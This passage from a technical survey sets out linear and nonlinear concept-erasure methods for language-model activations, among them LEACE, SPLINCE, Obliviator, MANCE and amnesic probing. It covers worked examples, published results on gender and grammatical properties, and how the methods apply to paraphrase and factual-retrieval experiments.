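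2. **Project.** Remove the direction that covaries with the concept. Because s and u are now perpendicular, removing s leaves u intact, at (u, 2u)/√5.

3. **Unwhiten.** Reverse the stretch, which gives (u, u), or (x2, x2) in the original terms.

The formula reaches the same point by calculating the part to remove and subtracting it. For a concept with two classes it can be written more simply. If a is the weight vector of the best least-squares probe, then

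r(h) = h − [a·(h − m)/(a·d)] d

LEACE uses the probe a to measure how much of the concept an activation contains, then moves the activation along the difference in means d. Mean projection uses d for both steps, and INLP uses a classifier's direction for both.

| Eraser | Edited activation | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3 |
| Mean projection or SAL | (0, x2) | 2 |
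| LEACE | (x2, x2) | 1 |

Mean projection and LEACE both remove s and keep u, so a newly trained probe would do equally well on either result. But a language model's later layers are already trained, and one that reads x1 would receive a constant zero after mean projection. After LEACE it would receive u, the best linear estimate of x1 that contains nothing about s. The difference between the methods depends on how the activations are correlated. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that projecting out the normalised difference in means is the same as LEACE when the activations have mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations.

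*LEACE* tests the method on last-layer BERT embeddings of short biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and profession. After erasure, linear classifiers could no longer predict gender from the embeddings. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting profession fell only slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%. Its true positive rate for a profession is the share of that profession's members whom the classifier identifies correctly. The root mean square gap in this rate between women and men, taken across professions, fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

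Refitting the profession classifier on the edited embeddings raised its accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap in true positive rate between women and men went back up to 0.158. Linear guardedness makes the average score for women equal to the average for men over the whole dataset. The true positive rate is calculated within each profession, where average scores can still differ, for example between female and male nurses.

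LEACE can also make activations longer, because its projection is oblique rather than orthogonal. When EleutherAI applied it at every layer of some models, the activations grew until the output was NaN (not a number). Taking a weighted average of LEACE's matrix and SAL's fixes this. Both matrices send d to zero, so any weighted average of them does too, and the researcher can choose the weights so that the total variance doesn't increase.

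### SPLINCE and the protection of facts

A small change to an activation can do more harm than a large one if it falls along a direction that a task depends on. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, therefore add a second condition to LEACE. The eraser must still reduce the covariance with the concept to zero, but it must also leave the covariance with a chosen task label unchanged. Their eraser makes the smallest mean squared change of any that meets both conditions. They called it SPLICE in the first version of the paper and later renamed it SPLINCE.

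In the two-number example, suppose the task score is f = s + u, so it is correlated with the concept. Its covariance with the activation is (2, 1), which LEACE changes to (1, 1). SPLINCE keeps it at (2, 1) by turning the activation into (2u, u). Doubling u in the first coordinate replaces the covariance that came from s, but it raises the mean squared change to the activation from 1 under LEACE to 2. If the score were u alone, LEACE would already preserve its covariance and the two erasers would be identical.

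This compensation grows as the angle between the two directions shrinks. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that a linear map that removes one direction and leaves the other unchanged must stretch some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine of that angle. This minimum is 2.3 when ρ is 0.9 and 7.1 when ρ is 0.99. No such map exists when the directions coincide.

Holsteg and colleagues tried the method on Llama language models. They scored professions for stereotyped gender (high for "plumber") and for factual gender (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). They then erased the stereotype score from the last layer and measured how much a one-unit rise in each score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she".

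| Model | Score | Unedited | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Factual | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | Factual | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Factual | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

SPLINCE kept more of the factual effect than LEACE in all three models. In both Llama 2 models, it raised the effect well above its original level. That may suit someone who wants a less biased model, but it complicates an experiment meant to find out what the original model was doing.

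To erase paraphrase while protecting facts, a researcher would give each prompt two labels, one for whether its two questions are paraphrases and one for the fact it asks about. The fact label could be the relation, such as "employed in" or "born in". CounterFact's 34 or so relations would give SPLINCE at most 33 directions to preserve. The edit would leave each relation's average activation unchanged and make paraphrase linearly unreadable. If factual retrieval still collapsed, the researcher could rule out merged relation averages as the cause.

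Other explanations would remain, because the model also needs information about the subject of the question. CounterFact has far more subjects than an activation has dimensions, so SPLINCE can't protect each one with its own label. A retrieval score that stayed high would be harder to interpret than under LEACE, because SPLINCE might have strengthened the signal for the relation, as it did for factual gender. It makes sense to run both erasers and compare the results. Holsteg and colleagues also report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers, where much of the processing of facts takes place.

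Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections remove the same directions, a linear classifier retrained on the edited activations without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) will make the same predictions with either one. LEACE, SAL and SPLINCE remove the same directions, so they will get the same result in a leakage check that uses such a classifier, even if they have very different effects on the frozen model.

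Another approach is to separate the concept from the task before erasure. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, learn a transformation that reduces the overlap between the two and then apply an existing eraser. Across several datasets and erasers, this raised accuracy in the group with the lowest accuracy by 21.89 percentage points on average, with similar leakage. They measure overlap as the share of one concept's readability that is lost when LEACE removes another. A researcher could use the same measure to predict how much erasing paraphrase would reduce the readability of the fact label. Their transformation is less suited to a frozen language model, whose later layers were trained on activations in their original form.

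### Stacked classifiers

Linear guardedness limits what one linear predictor can recover about a concept, but a language model applies many operations after the edit. Small neural networks used as probes can often recover a linearly erased concept. Even linear classifiers can do so if one takes another's output as its input. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows this with data in four quadrants of a plane.

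Suppose the activations are (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), all equally common, and the concept is present when the two numbers have the same sign. The mean activation is (0, 0) whether or not the concept is present, so the concept is linearly guarded. A linear classifier with four classes can still identify the quadrant, which determines whether the concept is present. This is possible because choosing the highest-scoring class is not a linear operation. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, a downstream classifier with only two classes can't leak the concept in this way. A language model's output layer chooses among thousands of tokens, so this result doesn't cover it. The example shows that a final linear layer can recover an erased concept, contrary to what some earlier work assumed.

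Paraphrase can have the same form, since it is a match between two meanings. If the two numbers represent the meanings of two questions, LEACE would leave every activation unchanged, and a fresh linear probe would score at chance. Later layers could still compare the two meanings and use the result. An unchanged retrieval score would be no evidence that the model can do without the paraphrase relation, because LEACE would have removed nothing. A linear probe run before the edit would reveal the problem, because it would already score at chance.

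### New examples

LEACE estimates means and covariances from a sample, and its guarantee is exact only for that sample. A linear probe trained and scored on the examples used to fit the eraser will be at chance by construction. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested probes on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 at chance. Linear probes scored exactly 0.5 every time on the fitting data, but on photographs of other people they averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the image model.

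The error shrinks as the sample grows. When the concept is easy to read before erasure, the squared difference between class means that remains on new data, measured in whitened activations, is proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. For GPT-2 XL, this ratio is 0.16 with 10,000 pairs and about 0.015 with the full PAWS dataset. With only 1,000 pairs, there are fewer examples than dimensions, so a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, and an eraser fitted to so few pairs will remove a lot of noise.

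### Concepts that survive within groups

A concept can be guarded, or unreadable, across a whole dataset but still readable within parts of it. *Null It Out* warned that gender might be guarded overall but recoverable among nurses, and in its profession-classification experiments, each round's classifier was trained on a single, randomly chosen profession. He et al. call such leakage within subsets conditional leakage and prove that it is often unavoidable. If a concept is associated with a task label, and the task's classes still have different mean activations after the edit, then it can't be guarded both overall and within every class.

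For paraphrase, lexical overlap plays the part of the task label. Take the unbalanced sample of 1,000 pairs again, with its two-number activations: overlap first and paraphrase second, each 1 or 0. LEACE sets the second number to 0.5 for every pair and changes the first as follows:

| | High overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Not a paraphrase | 1.3 | 0.3 |

Both rows average 0.5 when weighted by the number of pairs, so paraphrase is linearly guarded. But among the high-overlap pairs, every paraphrase has 0.7 and every non-paraphrase has 1.3, so a linear probe can separate the two perfectly. It can do the same among the low-overlap pairs. Before the edit, the first number encoded only overlap. In equalizing the overall averages, LEACE made that number depend on the paraphrase label too. A later layer with access to overlap could recover the label from the edited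 activation without error.

The reason lies in how covariance adds up. Let q be the share of high-overlap pairs, c_H and c_L the covariances between activation and paraphrase label within the high- and low-overlap groups, μ_H and μ_L the groups' mean activations, and r_H and r_L their shares of paraphrases. Then

Cov(h, z) = q c_H + (1 − q) c_L + q(1 − q)(r_H − r_L)(μ_H − μ_L)

Global erasure makes the total covariance between the activations and the paraphrase label zero. If overlap predicts paraphrase and is still readable after erasure, the covariance between overlap groups isn't zero, so the covariances within the groups have to cancel it. The same is true of SPLINCE when it protects overlap, because this keeps the between-group covariance nonzero and guarantees that the paraphrase label remains linearly readable within at least one group.

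He and colleagues found the effect in 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the rest. After LEACE, the best probe for the tube had an AUROC of 0.804, below the 0.886 expected from the diagnosis alone, so the erasure appeared to have worked. But among images with the same diagnosis, probes still reached 0.771. Most of that signal was nonlinear, though a linear probe scored 0.606. LEACE also cut a linear probe's AUROC for collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731.

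Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), removes the difference in means within each group but keeps the differences between groups. It brought the linear score for a collapsed lung back to 0.865, while the best probe for the tube within diagnoses scored 0.767, about the same as before. To separate conditional leakage from sampling error, they also fitted both erasers to the test images. A linear probe given the diagnosis then scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two groups after LEACE, but 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. These data are images rather than sentences, but the covariance formula holds for any kind of data.

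A paraphrase experiment can use ordinary LEACE software for this by changing the labels. Each pair gets two labels, one for each overlap group. The label for the pair's own group is 1 if the pair is a paraphrase and 0 if not, minus the group's share of paraphrases. The label for the other group is 0. In the unbalanced sample, this eraser moves every high-overlap pair to (1, 0.8) and every low-overlap pair to (0, 0.2). A probe can still guess paraphrase from overlap, but it can't distinguish paraphrases from other pairs within a group. This suits an experiment on meaning and wording better than global erasure does, because it removes what the paraphrase label adds to overlap and keeps overlap itself.

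Balancing the sample eliminates the last term of the formula, but it isn't always enough. In a real model, the direction that marks paraphrases among high-overlap pairs, where word order matters most, might differ from the one among low-overlap pairs, where synonyms matter most. If so, global LEACE would leave the concept readable in at least one group, because it removes only one direction for a yes-or-no label. TC-LEACE can remove one direction for each group, but it needs enough examples in every cell to estimate them. In the X-ray study, about 100 images with a tube but no collapsed lung were too few for 768 dimensions, and a linear probe could still detect the tube among new images without a collapsed lung. With either eraser, the researcher should score fresh probes separately on high-overlap and low-overlap pairs that were not used to fit the eraser.

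## Nonlinear erasure and how methods compare

LEACE can't erase whether two sentences are paraphrases when that depends on whether two numbers match, as in the four-quadrant example. If a and b represent the meanings of the two sentences, paraphrases are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and other pairs are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). After LEACE, a nonlinear probe can still classify every pair correctly using the product ab, which is 1 for paraphrases and −1 for other pairs.

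The relation would be linear if the activation included ab as a third number. The class means would then be (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), and a linear eraser could set the third number to zero. But the model's activation contains only a and b. Changing (1, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 0) gives a vector that doesn't correspond to any activation, since 1 times 1 isn't 0. An eraser has to change a or b to remove the relation from the activation itself.

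Removing the relation unavoidably loses some other information. Each edited activation must be equally likely to have come from a paraphrase or a non-paraphrase, so an eraser that follows a fixed rule must map a paraphrase and a non-paraphrase to the same point. Any two such activations share either a or b but not both, so the eraser can preserve at most one of a and b.

This matters for a retrieval experiment in which each prompt contains a reworded question followed by the question itself. Two erasers could both remove the paraphrase relation perfectly but affect retrieval differently. Retrieval might remain intact if the eraser keeps the meaning of the final question, but might be ruined if it keeps only the meaning of the reworded version.

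### Kernel erasure

A kernel computes the dot product two activations would have if each were expanded into a larger set of features. Squaring the ordinary dot product gives one such kernel, whose features include the product ab. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) applied RLACE's minimax game in feature spaces like this one. They then trained a small neural network to produce an ordinary vector whose features are as close as possible to the edited ones.

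The two-sentence example shows why this last step is difficult. The features are a, b and ab. The game removes ab, so the network must approximate the impossible point (a, b, 0). The vector that minimises the network's loss is about (0.59a, 0.59b). Both numbers shrink but keep their signs, so a probe that compares signs still finds every paraphrase.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method by erasing gender from GloVe embeddings, which are vectors for single words. Before the edit, probes identified gender with over 99% accuracy. Afterwards, a probe with the same kernel and settings as the eraser averaged 59% for polynomial kernels, 69% for Gaussian ones and 75% for Laplace ones. However, a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 97% accuracy, whichever kernel the eraser had used. Even a polynomial probe with different settings from the eraser's reached 98%. These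 results contradicted the researchers' hypothesis that a single kernel would capture all the information about gender. The edits did little other damage, as the correlation between the embeddings' word similarities and human ratings fell only from 0.400 to between 0.387 and 0.396.

### Matching whole distributions

LEACE gives paraphrases and non-paraphrases the same average activation. Density matching aims to give them the same distribution, so that no probe, linear or nonlinear, can tell them apart. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) does this with a projection called LEOPARD. Training adjusts the projection to shrink the distance between the two classes' average features under a Gaussian kernel, which has infinitely many features. This distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The researcher chooses how many dimensions the projection keeps.

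In the two-sentence example, a projection that keeps one dimension can succeed completely. If it keeps only a, each class is half 1 and half −1. Keeping only b also works, but keeping any other single direction does not. Along (1, 1), for example, paraphrases lie at the two ends and non-paraphrases all lie in the middle.

Erasing a concept from real embeddings requires removing many more dimensions. Saillenfest and Lemberger erased gender from BERT embeddings of biographies. Their best compromise applied a version of LEACE first and then kept 150 of the 768 dimensions. A nonlinear probe's accuracy on gender fell from 99.4% to 55.9%, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender, but accuracy on profession also fell, from 80.0% to 65.5%. They acknowledge that a projection may have to remove a large subspace when a model encodes a concept nonlinearly.

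Obliviator replaces the projection with a neural network. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain that kernel erasure failed because it protects against linear probes in one feature space, but a probe can apply further nonlinear steps to the same features. Obliviator instead minimises the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which sums the squared covariances between nonlinear functions of the edited activation and the label. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only when the edited activation and the label are independent.

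Obliviator works in rounds because removing all dependence at once tends to destroy other information. In each round, it trains an encoder whose output has low HSIC with the concept and high HSIC with the original activation. The encoder can also preserve dependence on labels for a task the researcher wants to protect. Obliviator then solves an eigenvalue problem to find functions of the encoder's output that covary with the information to be kept but not with the concept. The values of these functions become the input to the next round.

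On three datasets with frozen BERT embeddings and no task labels, the best earlier method left a probe's accuracy 8 to 12 percentage points above chance, while Obliviator reduced it to about chance. How much task accuracy was lost depended on the model and the labels. With DeepSeek's embeddings and profession labels, erasing gender only slightly reduced accuracy on profession. Akbari and colleagues also varied how strongly dialect was associated with the task of detecting happiness in tweets. In one version, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. The stronger the association, the more task accuracy fell when they erased dialect. Paraphrase and word overlap can be associated just as strongly, so balancing the sample remains important with a nonlinear eraser.

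In October 2026, a simpler method gave better results. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder to turn each activation X into a code Z, and a decoder to rebuild X from Z and the concept label C. One part of the loss penalises reconstruction errors, and the other penalises the HSIC between Z and C. The decoder gets the label for free, so the code only has to contain everything else. If Z is independent of C, and X determines C, then

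I(X; Z) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C)

Here I(X; Z) is the information the code keeps about the activation, H(X | C) is the uncertainty about the activation given the label, and H(X | Z, C) is the uncertainty that remains when the code is also known. The encoder can't change H(X | C), so better reconstruction means the code keeps more information. If reconstruction is perfect and the code is fully independent of the concept, no probe can recover the concept from the code, and no other independent code keeps more information about the activation. In the two-sentence example, a code can keep at most one bit, either a or b.

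The proof assumes that each activation comes from the concept and some other content, and that the two are independent. It also applies to ideal conditions that training on a finite sample may not reach. The independence assumption would fail for paraphrase in a sample where overlap predicts the label, although small violations did little harm in a simulation by Simai and colleagues.

They compared the method with Obliviator on the same kind of BERT representations of biographies. When accuracy on gender was about 56%, which is near chance, their codes allowed about 74% accuracy on profession, compared with about 61% for Obliviator with profession labels and 56% without them. The advantage persisted with GPT-2, DeepSeek and Llama, though erasure was less complete in the Llama comparison, where accuracy on gender was about 63%.

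### Following a probe's gradient

Iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP) turns INLP into a nonlinear method. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, train a small neural network to predict the concept and then move each activation towards the network's decision boundary, where both labels are equally likely. If f(h) is the network's score and the boundary is at zero, the edit is

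h′ = h − [f(h) / ‖∇f(h)‖²] ∇f(h)

where ∇f(h) is the direction in which the score rises fastest. They then train a new network on the edited activations and repeat. If f is linear, the formula is the projection used by INLP. If f is curved, one step may stop short of the boundary. A probe that multiplies the two numbers in the sentence example has the gradient (b, a), and one step moves (a, b) to (a/2, b/2). Further steps keep halving the numbers without changing their signs.

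IGBP does better on real embeddings than this example suggests. In a test on gender in GloVe embeddings, a nonlinear probe scored 94.4% after INLP, 92.5% after RLACE, 96.2% after kernel erasure and 69.9% after IGBP, which is still far above chance. A linear probe scored 60% or less after each method, so testing with a linear probe alone would have missed most of the remaining gender information.

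Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, published in July 2026, also follow a nonlinear probe's gradient, but they restrict the direction of each step. They assume that activations produced by ordinary text occupy a curved region with far fewer dimensions than the full space, called a manifold. A step out of that region might corrupt other information, so MANCE tries to stay inside it. Each round has three parts:

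1. Find the unedited activations nearest to the one being edited, and calculate the main directions in which they vary.
2. Keep only the part of the probe's gradient that lies along those directions, giving more weight to directions with more variation.
3. Take a step no longer than a tenth of the average distance to those neighbours.

MANCE runs for 60 rounds and retrains the probe every eight. A variant called MANCE+ applies LEACE first. MANCE++ also removes the two directions along which the covariances of the two classes differ most.

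This covariance step targets the kind of signal that LEACE misses in the two-sentence example. The covariance between a and b is 1 among paraphrases and −1 among non-paraphrases, so the classes differ along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Removing both directions erases the relation but also deletes both meanings. A realistic meaning would need more numbers. If each sentence's meaning had 50 numbers, and non-paraphrases were unrelated sentences, the covariances would differ equally along 100 directions, and removing two would leave 98. Avitan and colleagues found no benefit from removing more than two directions for the concepts they tested, but a match between two meanings could behave differently.

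### The July 2026 comparison

Avitan and colleagues compared the erasers on 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, using activations from each model's middle layer. They erased three concepts: gender, the safety of a response, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In each of the 39 settings, they trained a new neural probe for the erased concept on the edited activations and reported its accuracy minus that of always guessing the most common label. They also trained a probe for a control concept that the eraser was supposed to preserve, such as profession when they erased gender.

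The results below are for edits that lowered control accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. "At chance" means within half a percentage point of the accuracy from always guessing the same answer.

| Method | Average leakage (points) | Settings within the limit | Settings at chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 39 | 5 |
| INLP | 13.8 | 39 | 7 |
| IGBP | 9.4 | 38 | 4 |
| Obliviator | 4.0 | 39 | 13 |
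| MANCE | 2.0 | 39 | 20 |
| MANCE+ | 1.0 | 39 | 25 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 37 | 32 |

The number of settings in which a method meets the limit is called coverage, and it affects how to interpret the method's average leakage. Iterative erasers produce a series of edits, and the researchers chose the one with the least leakage among those that met the limit. If no edit met it, they left that setting out of the method's average. An eraser that did too much damage in every difficult setting could therefore average zero leakage from the easy ones alone.

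Their tests on photographs of faces gave a similar result. They erased 40 attributes, such as "male", and used the five most closely correlated attributes as controls. With the same 3-point limit, Obliviator had the lowest average leakage, at 0.0 points, but it covered only 15 attributes. MANCE++ averaged 2.6 points over 34 attributes, and INLP averaged 5.6 over all 40.

For the language models, the two settings that MANCE++ missed matter less because MANCE+ covered all 39, with an average leakage of only 1.0. Obliviator's coverage is less certain. One table in the paper lists it as within the limit in all 39 settings and at chance in 13, while another lists it as within the limit in 13.

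The best scores are probably a little too good for other reasons as well. The researchers chose each method's stopping point using the same test examples they used to measure its leakage, so methods with dozens of edits to choose from had many chances to land near zero, while LEACE had one. The probe also missed information in at least one case. For gender in Gemma 3 12B, it scored 53.9% after LEACE, no better than guessing, but 60.6% when the covariance step was applied on top of LEACE. Removing two more directions can't have added information about gender, so the probe must have missed information that remained after LEACE. Zero leakage in this comparison therefore means only that one small probe found nothing. Akbari and colleagues use a stricter check, training several kinds of nonlinear probe and reporting the highest accuracy.

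To test whether staying near ordinary activations helped, Avitan and colleagues also ran MANCE++ without that restriction. This version leaked 9.8 points and met the 3-point limit in only 30 settings. However, it also used one step size for every activation instead of adjusting the step size to the distance between neighbours, so the full method's advantage may have come partly from that adjustment.

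The comparison didn't include paraphrase or any other relation between two texts. Gender may be the best guide to how hard paraphrase would be to erase, because gender is correlated with profession much as paraphrase is with word overlap. When control accuracy could fall by at most 1 point, MANCE++ reduced the accuracy of predicting gender to chance in 3 of the 13 models. With a limit of 5 points, MANCE++ did this in 12 models and Obliviator in none.

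The sycophancy results are also encouraging, because nearly all the signal that LEACE left lay along two directions. After LEACE, the probe still averaged 69.3%, against 56.0% for guessing, and the covariance step reduced this to 56.3%. If the paraphrase relation in a real model were confined to as few directions, a small addition to LEACE might be enough to remove it.

### Putting the edited vector back

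An eraser is useful as a control only if the rest of the model can run on its output. Obliviator's output usually can't go back into the model, because its length depends on how many functions the eigenvalue step keeps. The codes of Simai and colleagues aren't in the model's activation space either. LEACE, LEOPARD, IGBP and MANCE all return vectors of the original length.

The decoder of Simai and colleagues can turn the code back into an activation. A researcher could give it the same label, such as "paraphrase", for every prompt. If the code is independent of the original label, the decoded activation will be too. But the model would then always receive an activation typical of a paraphrase, rather than one with no information either way. In the two-sentence example, if the code is a, the decoder would produce (a, a) for "paraphrase" and (a, −a) for "not a paraphrase". Both would overwrite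 the final question's meaning. Comparing retrieval under the two labels would test how the model responds to an apparent match, but this isn't quite the same as erasing the relation.

Reconstruction errors are another obstacle. When Simai and colleagues used the method to make Qwen2.5-7B's writing less toxic, they found that replacing the whole activation at every token could let errors accumulate. They instead decoded the activation once with each label and added the difference to the original activation. They edited only the last layer, so no further layers had to process the result. The average toxicity score fell from 0.163 to 0.074, while perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the unedited model, rose from 3.44 to 3.81. Adding only the difference is risky for a control, because whatever the decoder fails to reconstruct stays in the activation, including any trace of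 the concept.

MANCE doesn't use the decoder, and its small steps should keep activations close to those the model normally handles. But Avitan and colleagues measured the effects with newly trained probes and didn't run the rest of the language model on the edited activations. Fitting MANCE took about eight minutes in a setting where LEACE took four seconds, and each new prompt requires another search for neighbours.

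Nonlinear erasers also need a different control edit. Deleting random directions is a suitable control for a projection, but MANCE moves each activation by a different amount and in a different direction. An eraser fitted to shuffled labels is still a fair baseline if it moves activations about as far as the real one does. For LEOPARD, a random projection that deletes 618 of 768 dimensions would be a fair comparison, but it might do so much damage that retrieval would fail regardless of the concept.

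### Whether linear erasure is enough

*LEACE* gives a reason to skip nonlinear erasure. Interpretability research has often found that networks represent features as directions, so erasing those directions may remove everything the network can use. A nonlinear probe might still find traces of the concept, but they wouldn't affect the model's behaviour if no later layer used them. By this argument, the 18.6 points of leakage after LEACE show that information remains, but not that the model uses it.

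The argument can fail for the matching bits because a single MLP layer after the edit can turn them into a linear feature with two neurons. One neuron computes max(0, a + b) and the other computes max(0, −a − b), so their outputs sum to 2 for paraphrases and 0 for non-paraphrases. Transformers also routinely compare pieces of text, since attention takes dot products between vectors computed at different tokens.

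Applying LEACE at every layer only partly solves the problem. Once one layer represents the relation linearly, the eraser at the next layer can remove it. But the model might use the relation without ever storing it as a separate feature. Suppose f is 1 or −1 depending on some fact about the question, and is independent of a and b. A layer could compute abf, which combines the match with the fact. This product averages zero among both paraphrases and non-paraphrases, so LEACE would not remove it.

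Guarding against every possible nonlinear probe is probably unrealistic. *LEACE* conjectures that this is intractable without destroying other information, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, an activation could hold the concept in encrypted form, and nobody could efficiently find and remove it. The matching bits are a very simple cipher. The number a is a random key, and b is the label multiplied by that key, so neither number alone reveals anything about the label.

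A control doesn't need protection that strong. It only needs to keep the model's remaining layers from extracting the concept, because information they can't extract can't influence the answer. *LEACE* notes that a model can't use a concept if no probe in some class can predict it, provided the class is expressive enough relative to the model. A sensible test would therefore use probes built like the remaining layers, including attention across tokens, instead of relying on one small network that sees a single vector.

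How much the leftover nonlinear information matters also depends on the result. If retrieval falls after LEACE, this information doesn't undermine the finding, because removing only the linear part was enough to cause the fall. The researcher still has to rule out collateral damage, and a stronger eraser would make that harder. If retrieval doesn't fall, the leftover information matters a great deal, since the model may have used it to answer. It then makes sense to repeat the test with a nonlinear eraser and to check separately that the meaning of the final question is still readable.

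## Experiments that erase grammatical properties, and checks on their reliability

Researchers have tested concept erasure on language models mostly with grammar. Grammatical properties are easy to label word by word, and a model that produces fluent English almost certainly uses them, so the experiments test the method as much as the models. The early results look weaker now, because some of the effects are smaller with better erasers and later studies have found several ways an eraser can remove the wrong information.

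### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues ran the first large set of these experiments in 2020, using BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words. They erased six properties of words from its last layer, one at a time: dependency label (the word's grammatical relation to another word), fine-grained part of speech, coarse part of speech, the type of thing the word names, if any (such as a person or place), whether a phrase starts at the word, and whether a phrase ends there. They applied INLP until a new linear classifier's accuracy was within one percentage point of the accuracy from always guessing the most common label. They then ran BERT's word-prediction layer on the edited activations.

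In the first set of runs, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy started at about 94%. All figures are percentages except the number of directions.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | Most common label | Word prediction after erasure | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
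| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Phrase start | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The last column is the random-direction control, with the same number of directions removed. Coarse part of speech passes this test easily, since erasing it lowered accuracy by 32 points and random removal lowered it by only 4 or 5. The dependency result is much less convincing, because INLP had removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and random removal lowered accuracy nearly as much. When the word to be predicted was hidden, INLP removed 820 directions for dependency, more than BERT has dimensions, so nothing useful can have remained. Real and random erasure then both gave 4.67% accuracy.

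The experiment's best-known finding is that probe accuracy did not predict how much the model used a property. Probes could tell where phrases started and ended far better than chance, yet erasing those properties slightly improved word prediction. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was close to zero. Six is a small sample for a correlation, but the phrase-boundary result is enough to show that probes can detect a property that the rest of the model does not use. Here, the rest of the model was only the word-prediction layer. When words were hidden, erasing phrase starts at layers 5 and 7 did some harm to prediction, so BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not at the end.

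Elazar and colleagues added a second control for damage to other information. They gave the edited model the correct label for each word, retrained the prediction layer, and checked whether accuracy recovered. With coarse part-of-speech labels, accuracy rose to 97.3%, above the original 94.1%. With dependency labels it reached only 73.8%, so INLP must have removed much more than dependency information.

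An average can also hide large differences between types of words. When the words were hidden, erasing coarse part of speech reduced accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3% and on determiners, such as "the", from 82.3% to 16.6%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%, and random removal accounted for almost half of that drop. Most answers to factual questions are nouns, so a large average effect on word prediction is weak evidence of an effect on factual retrieval.

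### Recovery by later layers

When Elazar and colleagues erased a property from an earlier layer and trained new probes on the layers after it, the property often came back. With visible words, erasing coarse part of speech at any of the first seven layers lowered later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 points, while erasing it in the second half of the network lowered it by 17 to 46 points. The property probably comes back because the activation still identifies the word, and a few more layers are enough to recompute its part of speech. With hidden words, erasure in the early layers had a larger effect. After erasure at layer 2, later probes scored between 32.7% and 42.1%, not far above the 31.8% for always guessing the most common label.

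Erased information can also reappear in later layers outside language models. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, studied a transformer that predicts a galaxy's redshift, a measure related to its distance. They used LEACE on the first block's output to erase how spread out the galaxy looks, but a probe could read this property again one layer later. The erasure still supported their conclusion that the model relies on the property. They had already reached that conclusion by replacing each galaxy's image with a compact blob of the same brightness, which reduced the share of variation in redshift that the model explained from 93% to 56%. Even when a probe can read an erased property again, the prediction may not recover, perhaps because the rebuilt information arrives too late or in a form that later layers can't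 use.

Recovery of the erased information is a particular risk in paraphrase experiments. Suppose a prompt contains a reworded question followed by the original, and the researcher erases the information that they match from the last token's activation. The earlier tokens' activations still encode both questions, so attention at the next layer can compare them again.

### The 2023 repeat and concept scrubbing

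*LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment in 2023 with visible words and a set of 18 tags. INLP removed 18 directions in each of 20 rounds, 360 in total, and a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common tag. LEACE removed 17 directions, the most that 18 tags can require. The two methods also gave different results for where BERT uses part of speech. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had only a mild effect until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11.

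Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect for visible words at layer 11, even though they used INLP. At each layer, they had subtracted the damage from removing an equal number of random directions. The random baseline in the 2023 repeat removed only 18 directions, a fair comparison for LEACE but not for INLP, which removes hundreds. INLP's peak at layer 6 therefore probably shows where losing that many directions damages BERT most, whatever those directions encode.

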